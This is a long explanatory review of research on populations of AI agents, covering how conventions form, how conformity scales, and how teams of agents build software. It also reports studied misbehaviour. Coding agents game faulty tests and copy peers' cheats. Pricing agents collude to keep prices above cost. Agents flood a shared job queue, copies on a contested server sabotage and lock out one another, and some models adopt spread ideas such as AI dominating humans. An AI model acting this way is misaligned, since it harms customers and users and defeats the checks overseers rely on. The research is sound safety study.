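In a small group, luck at the start can decide the outcome. Suppose every agent begins by picking one of two words at random. With ten agents, the share picking a given word has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a seven-to-three start is common. The more common word then fills the agents' short records, and the group settles on it. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is 1.6 points. The group begins almost evenly divided, so a slight tilt in the agents' responses has time to take effect. A weaker tilt needs a larger group to outweigh luck, which helps explain why the threshold varies so much.

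For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the random draws with an equation. Let x_k be the fraction of agents whose record is k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave record k when they play again, and the double sum counts agents that arrive at it. The equation has no random element, so a population that starts with empty records always ends in the same state.

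In some cases, agreement on the losing word would also be stable if the group reached it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a study of norms in language models, notes that groups above the threshold never reach that agreement from the usual start. But a large group could presumably keep it if someone had filled the agents' records beforehand, so testers also need to know a group's history.

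These results partly support the argument that a population has no behaviour beyond its shared policy. The 1,365 stored entries are all measurements of a single copy, and together they determine what the group does. But nobody could tell from any one entry which word would win. To find out, the researchers had to simulate the group or solve the equation, which was possible only because the agents saw so little. An agent that reads documents and code has far too many possible contexts to list.

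### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agreement among agents that had no rewards or memory. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each group started evenly split between two arbitrary letters. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the current letters of all the others, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The prompt did not ask the agents to agree or to follow the majority. The program also swapped the letters at random so that a model's bias toward one letter could not decide the result.

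Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms lining up in a magnet.

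An agent that chooses this way adds 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm) to the balance on average. The majority therefore grows when tanh(βm) is larger than m, and the group comes to rest when

m = tanh(βm).

In a group split 60 to 40 (m = 0.2), the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 58% if β is 0.8. That is less than the majority's current share, so the group drifts back to an even split. If β is 1.5, the probability is 65%, and the majority grows until m ≈ 0.86, where about 93% of the agents agree. When β is below 1, the group can settle only at m = 0, so no lasting majority forms.

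Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. When β is well above 1, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. The group can quickly reach full agreement only if this number is below about one, so β must exceed half the natural logarithm of N.

| Majority force β | Share supporting the majority option | Largest group that soon agrees fully (approximate) |
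|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | None, except by chance |
| 1.5 | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 400 |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 1,100 |

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force, or tendency to follow the majority, was still above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence at that size is thin because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement comes from a single run.

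These limits arose because most models' majority force weakened as the group grew, while the force needed for agreement increased. Poor counting does not seem to be the reason. When asked for the more frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, though it was much worse at reaching agreement.

The paper's title compares these groups with human groups, which by a debated estimate can hold together informally up to about 150 to 300 people. The comparison is weak because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

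### Groups that settle against their members' preference

Most real choices have some meaning, and models often prefer one option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran a similar experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They added a bias term h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

If the majority force is strong enough, a group that starts on the option its members disfavour can stay there. Under the formula, this can happen in a large group at β = 1.5 if an agent would choose its preferred option no more than about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split. At β = 3, the limit is about 93%. A group may therefore not follow even a strong preference found in a test of one copy.

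The researchers saw this with 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, choosing whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. Groups that began evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 90% began with biological sex, virtually every group stayed with it. The researchers could also move a group to biological sex by adding 35 agents that always held that opinion, and the group did not move back after they removed those agents. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's groups always returned to renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, by which they mean only that the groups hold the opposite opinion to the one they would reach from an even split.

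### Why one group size is a poor guide to another

In the naming game, larger groups usually agreed more predictably, while in the first majority experiment they often failed to agree. The results differ because of what each agent sees. A naming-game agent sees at most five past interactions whether the population has ten members or a million, so its policy stays the same and only the role of luck changes. In the majority experiment, every new member adds a line to each agent's prompt, which may change how the agents respond. An engineer who enlarges a group of agents may change the role of luck, the agents' responses, or both.

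Which agents can meet also affects which word wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, took the stored probabilities from the naming-game study and let agents meet only fixed neighbours. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger groups. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Larger groups made the result more certain in both arrangements, but favoured a different word in each. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

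Limiting which agents could meet had a more consistent effect on committed minorities. For most models, a minority could convert a population on a network more easily than one in which everyone could meet, so tests that mix agents freely may overstate how well a deployed group would resist. In the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, a typical minority had to make up 16% of the population to convert the rest if its members were placed at random, 3% if those members held the best-connected positions, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones.

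### Objections from training data and real work

One objection is that the models learned the game in training. Barrie and Törnberg described the setup to 14 models in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. The agents might therefore be reproducing published research instead of forming their own convention. Barrie and Törnberg also report that the original code trimmed an agent's list of names after a match, which would make further matches more likely.

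Training data may well explain why the groups agree, but it explains less well which word they agree on, because the theory of coordination games gives no reason for Llama to settle on "his" and QwQ on "her". *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes this point about the differences between models. The method in the group-size study also has no trimming step, since a full record loses its oldest entry. For safety, the effect of the habit matters more than its origin, because deployed copies have the same training.

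A harder objection to answer is that word games with short memories reveal little about agents with real tasks. A working agent may have a long history, a goal set by its user and ways to check its answer. Flint and colleagues accept that the biases they measured are specific to this task and are not a conflict with human values. They found the same general pattern with other memory lengths and payoffs. When agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, groups of neutral agents still developed a bias, which was stronger in larger groups, but the researchers did not establish whether reversals also occur in that setting. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agents reached agreement in a naming game even without rewards.

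None of these variations had a correct answer for the agents to find. A coding agent that copies a peer's mistake may see its code fail, and that could lead it to stop agreeing with the peer, although conformity also occurs in working teams. The naming-game results apply most directly when nothing outside the group favours one option, as when agents choose a file format, a label or one of two equally good tools. Copies that work together make many such choices, and most are harmless.

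The experiments show that group size alone can change the outcome, even with the same weights and instructions, which is a good reason for testers to vary it. The specific thresholds are much less useful, because all four models in the group-size study date from 2024 or early 2025, and even within this one simple game the threshold differed by a factor of about 5,000 between combinations of model and words.

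## Agent teams building software: clashing work, copied errors and false consensus

When Anthropic ran groups of its own models on shared projects in 2026, the models' work often clashed or came out strangely alike. Agents that write software can test their work by running it, which should limit how far they drift into agreeing without good reason. But other researchers have found agents passing on mistakes and copying another agent's cheating, especially when the outside check was itself faulty.

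### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions: one told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves.

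The more useful results concern how the agents combined their work. In a shared repository, an agent prepares its changes separately and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the main version. If two agents have edited the same lines differently, someone has to reconcile the edits first. Anthropic counted the share of pull requests that each group merged, and also measured code sharing, or how much an agent worked in files that others had written. If an agent wrote a fraction o of a file, others wrote 1 − o. Averaging over files, with each weighted by o, gives

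code sharing = Σ o(1 − o) / Σ o.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. One that works only in its own files scores 0, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

In groups of 80, the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because the typical agent stayed in files it had written almost alone. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, kept a high merge rate while working in shared files.

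A lone agent has no other agents to conflict with, so its merge rate would have revealed none of this. But merge rate measures friction and is weak evidence of quality. Sonnet 5's groups did not produce a good game either, and a group could merge all its work without reviewing any of it.

Sharing work can hurt performance even with only two agents. Stanford researchers tested coding agents in pairs with a benchmark called CooperBench. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best agents lost nearly half their capability when two shared the work.

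### A bug search that suits a group

Looking for security flaws is easier to divide among agents because one agent's missed bug does not break another agent's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

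With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The group also used more computing, at 27 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) compared with 6.5 million. It used about 100,000 tokens per finding, while the independent agents used about 310,000, so the group still looks about three times as efficient.

However, roughly half of the group's findings lay outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Excluding those findings doubles the group's token use to about 200,000 per finding, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' figure. One side had only 21 findings, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

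Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common, but those 12 were more than half of the independent agents' findings, and the group missed just nine of their bugs. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which is a real benefit of working as a group. The comparison cannot show how much of the group's advantage came from cooperation and how much from being free to search anywhere. Independent agents with the same freedom would have been a better comparison, but Anthropic does not report such a run.

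### The same idea many times over

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch, or separate line of work, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

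A duplicated branch name is only a nuisance. Sameness matters more when a team relies on its members to check one another, because copies that make the same mistake will also tend to overlook it. The variance formula for correlated failure gives a rough idea of the loss. If N agents' errors have a correlation of r, averaging their judgements is about as reliable as averaging

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent judgements. With 80 agents and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, that is only nine.

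### Lying scouts and hidden facts

Agents that depend on one another also have to decide whom to believe. In Anthropic's test with one lying scout among four, nobody told the listening agent that a source might be unreliable. It could find out only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie eventually contradicted honest reports. Anthropic's baselines include one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. Mythos 5 did much better than the Sonnet models, and newer models generally came closer to the best possible decisions, which suggests that they noticed more of the contradictions.

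A second experiment tested the opposite problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three strengths for A and one for B, although B is the stronger candidate.

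Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, on decisions like hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The other models' groups would have done better by tossing one coin for the whole group, which would have been right half the time.

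It is tempting to fix the first problem by making agents more sceptical, but that would worsen the second. Suppose the facts that everyone can see favour option A by 2 points, and one peer reports a fact worth 3 points to option B, which nobody else can confirm. If the listener multiplies unconfirmed reports by a weight w, it switches to B when

3w > 2,

that is, when w is above two-thirds. With a lying scout, w should be below that level. With an honest colleague who holds the decisive fact, it should be above. No single value works for both, because the listener sees the same thing in each case: one peer who disagrees with the apparent consensus.

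Agents can avoid this trade-off by weighting each report according to its source. They should trust a scout less if it has contradicted two others, but still listen to a colleague with no such record. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this, such as courts that discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, while agents usually meet with no reputation to lose. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so a model can improve on both at once. It presumably judged individual reports better, since a general change in trust would have helped in one test and hurt in the other.

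### Where teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, drawn from seven software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, including cases where agents disobeyed the task's specification. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 24% came from inadequate checking. In one case, a team checked that its chess program compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess.

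Failures between agents were therefore a minority, and a single agent could also disobey a specification or skip a test. The taxonomy describes how teams fail but doesn't show that working in a team caused the failures. It also covers only agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that serve different people and hold private information. Some of the added failures, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability the task needs, have no counterpart in the earlier taxonomy.

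To measure how teamwork itself affects performance, researchers have to give one agent and a team the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They matched the total computation, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, and some did both. In other teams, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without checking them.

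| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was close to zero. Teams helped most in financial analysis, where different agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. They did worst in the crafting game, where each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages. Software repair fell in between, but Kim and colleagues tested each combination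 on only 20 problems, so small differences mean little.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures created, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The rate of wrong answers rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. In software repair, for example, a single agent failed on 47.8% of problems and independent agents failed on 55.6%, a ratio of 1.16. Independent agents never read one another's work, so the 17.2 cannot come from agents copying mistakes, and it is better evidence for the value of checking than for errors spreading between agents.

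### Who goes first

Errors can cascade only when agents read what earlier agents wrote. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied these cascades in loan decisions instead of code, although a chain of code reviewers could work the same way. Four copies of a model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers ran the same 5,760 invented applications through different orderings of the four roles (24 are possible).

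Changing only the order in which the agents went changed how many applicants got a loan. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper gives two sets of figures. For the smallest model, with three billion parameters, the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates is about 28 percentage points in one passage and 59 in another. For the large models, the gap is either 14 points or at least 21.

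Agents built on small models corrected about 20% of earlier errors, while agents built on large ones corrected fewer than 0.1% and agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time. At least some of this agreement must have come from later agents deferring to earlier ones, because the order of the agents mattered. If all four would have reached the same decision alone, the order would have made no difference.

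A simple model shows what such a drop in correction does to a longer chain. Let e be the chance that an agent spoils correct work, and c the chance that it repairs work that arrives wrong. If x is the chance that the work is wrong before an agent handles it, the chance afterwards is

x(1 − c) + (1 − x)e.

As work passes through more agents, the chance that it is wrong approaches e/(e + c). Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of introducing an error (e). If agents repair 20% of the errors they receive (c), the chance of wrong work is about 8% after ten agents and levels off at about 9%. If they repair only 0.1%, it reaches 18% after ten agents and 62% after fifty. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, lowering e, but nearly all the mistakes it did make would survive.

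Bajaj and colleagues removed the ordering effect by having the four agents decide separately and a fifth agent combine their answers. With the smallest model, however, the fifth agent approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. Llama 70B did better in that role, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. This result depended on both the scale of the model and how the agents interacted, although the paper's title says that safety depends on interaction and not on scale.

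### A shortcut that teammates copy

Accidental errors spread because nobody notices them, but agents can also copy behavior they know is against the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong expected answer.

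Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of one another's code. A program labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

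That contrast probably overstates the effect. The cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, so agents on problems that invite cheating were also more likely to see a cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
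| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat still made a large difference to every model in the table. GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting point has a separate cause, a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. This sentence alone raised cheating by single agents to 30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who saw an empty record and whose instructions lacked the sentence. The sentence produced the first cheats before any agent had copied another.

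Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This does not show that Claude models in general are immune. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes tests in which ordinary coding agents read code from agents that researchers had trained to cheat. According to Vaid's account of that work, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the openly available models copied almost none, but some may have lacked the skill to make the trick work.

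An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing it a working method and, through the "accepted" label, suggesting that the method is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated, so rejecting a cheat does not stop others from learning it if they can still read the code.

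The habit also carried over to new work in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads through a large network evidently depends a great deal on the task.

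Because a planted record is enough to cause most of this, a tester could reproduce it with one live agent, as expected from the argument about one shared policy. But the tester would need the right record. Agents copied the cheats in 48 of 84 cases when real agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. This is more direct evidence than Anderson had that convincing peer material is hard to produce artificially.

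### Attitudes and self-copying ideas

Vaid's agents copied a technique that solved their immediate problem. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested whether interacting with antisocial agents changes a model more generally. They gave four models yes-or-no questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, had them play three-player games of cooperation and betrayal, and then repeated the questions. After games among ordinary players, Llama 3.3 70B's Machiavellianism score rose by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When one opponent had instructions to win by any means, the score rose by 36 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 also became more antisocial, while Qwen2.5 scored lower on most of the antisocial traits and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed little.

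Repeating the models' original instructions during the game often made matters worse, perhaps because those instructions began by calling the model a competitive game player. It worked better to remind the models of cooperative statements they had agreed with before the game, which cut Llama's 36-point rise to 4 points. Questionnaires show how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts in a later task.

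*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such spread is manageable. The researchers designed ideas to spread between agents, using another model to rewrite the messages over many generations and keep the most contagious. One agent in a coding team of six received the idea and could only send messages to the others. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents dropped its assignment and began writing software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas spread less well. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model took up the idea that AI should dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

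In a second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation memory after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent that has the idea passes it on with probability p at each meeting, it needs more than 1/p meetings for the idea to keep spreading. Agents that had stored an instruction in the file that loads at the start of every session passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had stored it in another file passed it on 17% of the time, so they would need about six.

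A short warning about self-spreading ideas prevented all infections in this setting, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that would get past it. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

Warnings were less reliable against Vaid's shortcut. When an honest agent posted one in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled accepted. This is probably because a self-copying idea has to include a request to pass it on, which a model can recognise if it knows to look for one. Agents adopt a shortcut without any such request, because it gets their own work past the check, and they come across it because reading colleagues' code is part of the job. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted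 only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach a team before any work gets that label. Vaid leaves to future experiments whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would also stop the copying.

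## Agents with opposed goals: price setting, a flooded job queue and a contested server

Agents in a software team share the goal of a working program, but agents that set prices for rival shops, compete for places in a queue or have conflicting orders can gain at one another's expense. In some tests, such agents have cooperated with one another and overcharged their customers. In others, they have fought over a resource until it was of little use to any of them.

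### Why competing prices should fall to cost

In Bertrand competition, a standard economic model, sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 90 customers per round are willing to pay up to 16. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 units and earns 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 gets all 90 customers and earns about 539. The others then have a reason to charge 15.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is about 10. It stops there because a seller that charged more would get no customers, and going below 10 would mean selling at a loss.

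A higher price can last only if the sellers hold back from undercutting, which may be rational when they meet repeatedly. Let π be the sellers' total profit per round at the high price, n the number of sellers and δ the probability that there will be another round. Suppose also that one act of undercutting ends the restraint for good, so that nobody earns anything afterwards. A seller that holds back expects π/n in each round, or (π/n)/(1 − δ) in total, while a seller that undercuts gets about π once. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if

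δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In theory, larger groups of sellers find it harder to keep prices up, because the chance of another round must be at least two-thirds for three sellers and at least seven-eighths for eight.

### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can learn to collude tacitly on their own. The programs used Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of how much each price would eventually earn in each situation. Two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut with low prices of their own, then return to the high price.

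Later researchers disputed whether the programs were really coordinating or just had not tried enough prices. But Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites real-market evidence from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, so the software would have seemed harmless to anyone who studied a single adopter.

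Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so firms seemed unlikely to use it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced it with language models, which need no training on the market. The researchers first checked which model set prices best as a monopolist, and chose GPT-4. This was in effect a single-copy test, and it could not have revealed collusion because a monopolist has no rival.

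They then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next round. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority but did not mention coordination, or that the competitor was also a program. With one version of the instructions, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower with a second version, which encouraged aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but they were still above the competitive level.

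To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and let the runs continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so worry about price wars was one cause. It may not have been the main one, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

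### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in 2026 with three to eight agents. Each agent bought at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

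Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents used a public board that listed their prices to match one another to the penny. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because sellers in perfect competition also charge the same price, in this case about 10. Anthropic calls the outcome collusion but does not give the prices, so the cost to customers is unclear. A public board could support high prices, because if rivals match every cut by the next round, a seller can expect only one round of extra sales from undercutting them.

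The difference between the two versions could matter in court because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. An investigator could find one in the private messages, but on the public board would see only sellers reacting to one another's prices. Banning private messages between pricing agents would therefore remove the best evidence of collusion and might not stop it.

### When the rivals run different models

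Rivals that use different models might collude less, because each is harder for the others to predict. Lee tested this in October 2026 with markets of four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The products differed slightly, so the cheapest seller did not take every customer. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while its rivals held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. If the rivals then competed, its profit would fall to 0.08 per round, erasing the gain within two rounds.

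Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because their agents competed.

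As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones, but the market with one agent of each model was significantly less collusive. In the other mixed markets, the effect depended on which models were present. Gemini agents opened at the highest price and stayed high, and markets that included them were more collusive than the corresponding uniform markets. Claude agents colluded the most among themselves, but they lowered their prices when rivals did, so adding them to a market made it less collusive. A population test that used only copies of Claude would have misrepresented its effect on other sellers.

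The Gemini agents raised the price, but DeepSeek and Claude agents priced a few cents below them and took a larger share of the profit. Regulators who penalise the firm that leads prices upward might therefore miss the firms that gain the most.

### A flooded queue and a simultaneous betrayal

Sellers that keep prices high forgo a quick gain for a larger shared one. In two other Anthropic experiments, agents failed to make the same trade-off, even though cooperating would not have harmed any customers.

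In the first case, agents managed job queues on a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, and quickly wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

Each agent's choice was sensible on its own. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system fills each free place from the requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent doubles its rate, it sends 2 of every 11 requests and its share rises to 18%. If all ten double their rates, each is back at 10% and the system has twice as many requests to process. The agents then have the same reason to double their rates again. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

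Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted from more patient agents, so the 117 does not measure how much work the flood prevented. As a remedy, Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common rules, but notes this would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. An engineer could instead limit how often each agent may send a request, which would depend on neither.

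The second experiment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Anthropic's agents, which could talk to one another between choices, all settled on the same strategy and then defected together, which sharply reduced their total rewards.

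Anthropic gives this as an example of how alike its agents are. An agent that betrays its partner gets 5 points if the partner cooperates, but a partner with the same weights and a similar history is likely to betray at the same moment, and both then get 1. Their similarity could have been a reason to cooperate instead, because if two copies choose alike, the only possible results are 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for betraying. The agents either did not reason this way or did not act on it.

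The agents acting as sellers in the pricing game faced much the same choice, but they kept cooperating. Anthropic does not explain the difference. A model's behavior in one such game is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another.

### Three languages on one server

Anthropic based its contested-server experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. Each episode had three copies of one model, each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a server that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

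Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' work by shutting down rival programs, cutting off access and disguising their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one copy locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, every copy accepted a truce, or the conflict was never settled.

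| Model | How the episodes went |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or were never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most were settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most were settled within two hours, some by force first and a truce later |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, some after an earlier lockout |

Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not necessarily make a model more cooperative. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models did worst, so the conclusion rests on what happened before the truce. Mythos models often locked out the other copies before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a working server, a lockout could do damage that a later truce would not repair. The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the claim, that the most capable models were good at ending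 conflicts but did not reliably avoid force before doing so.

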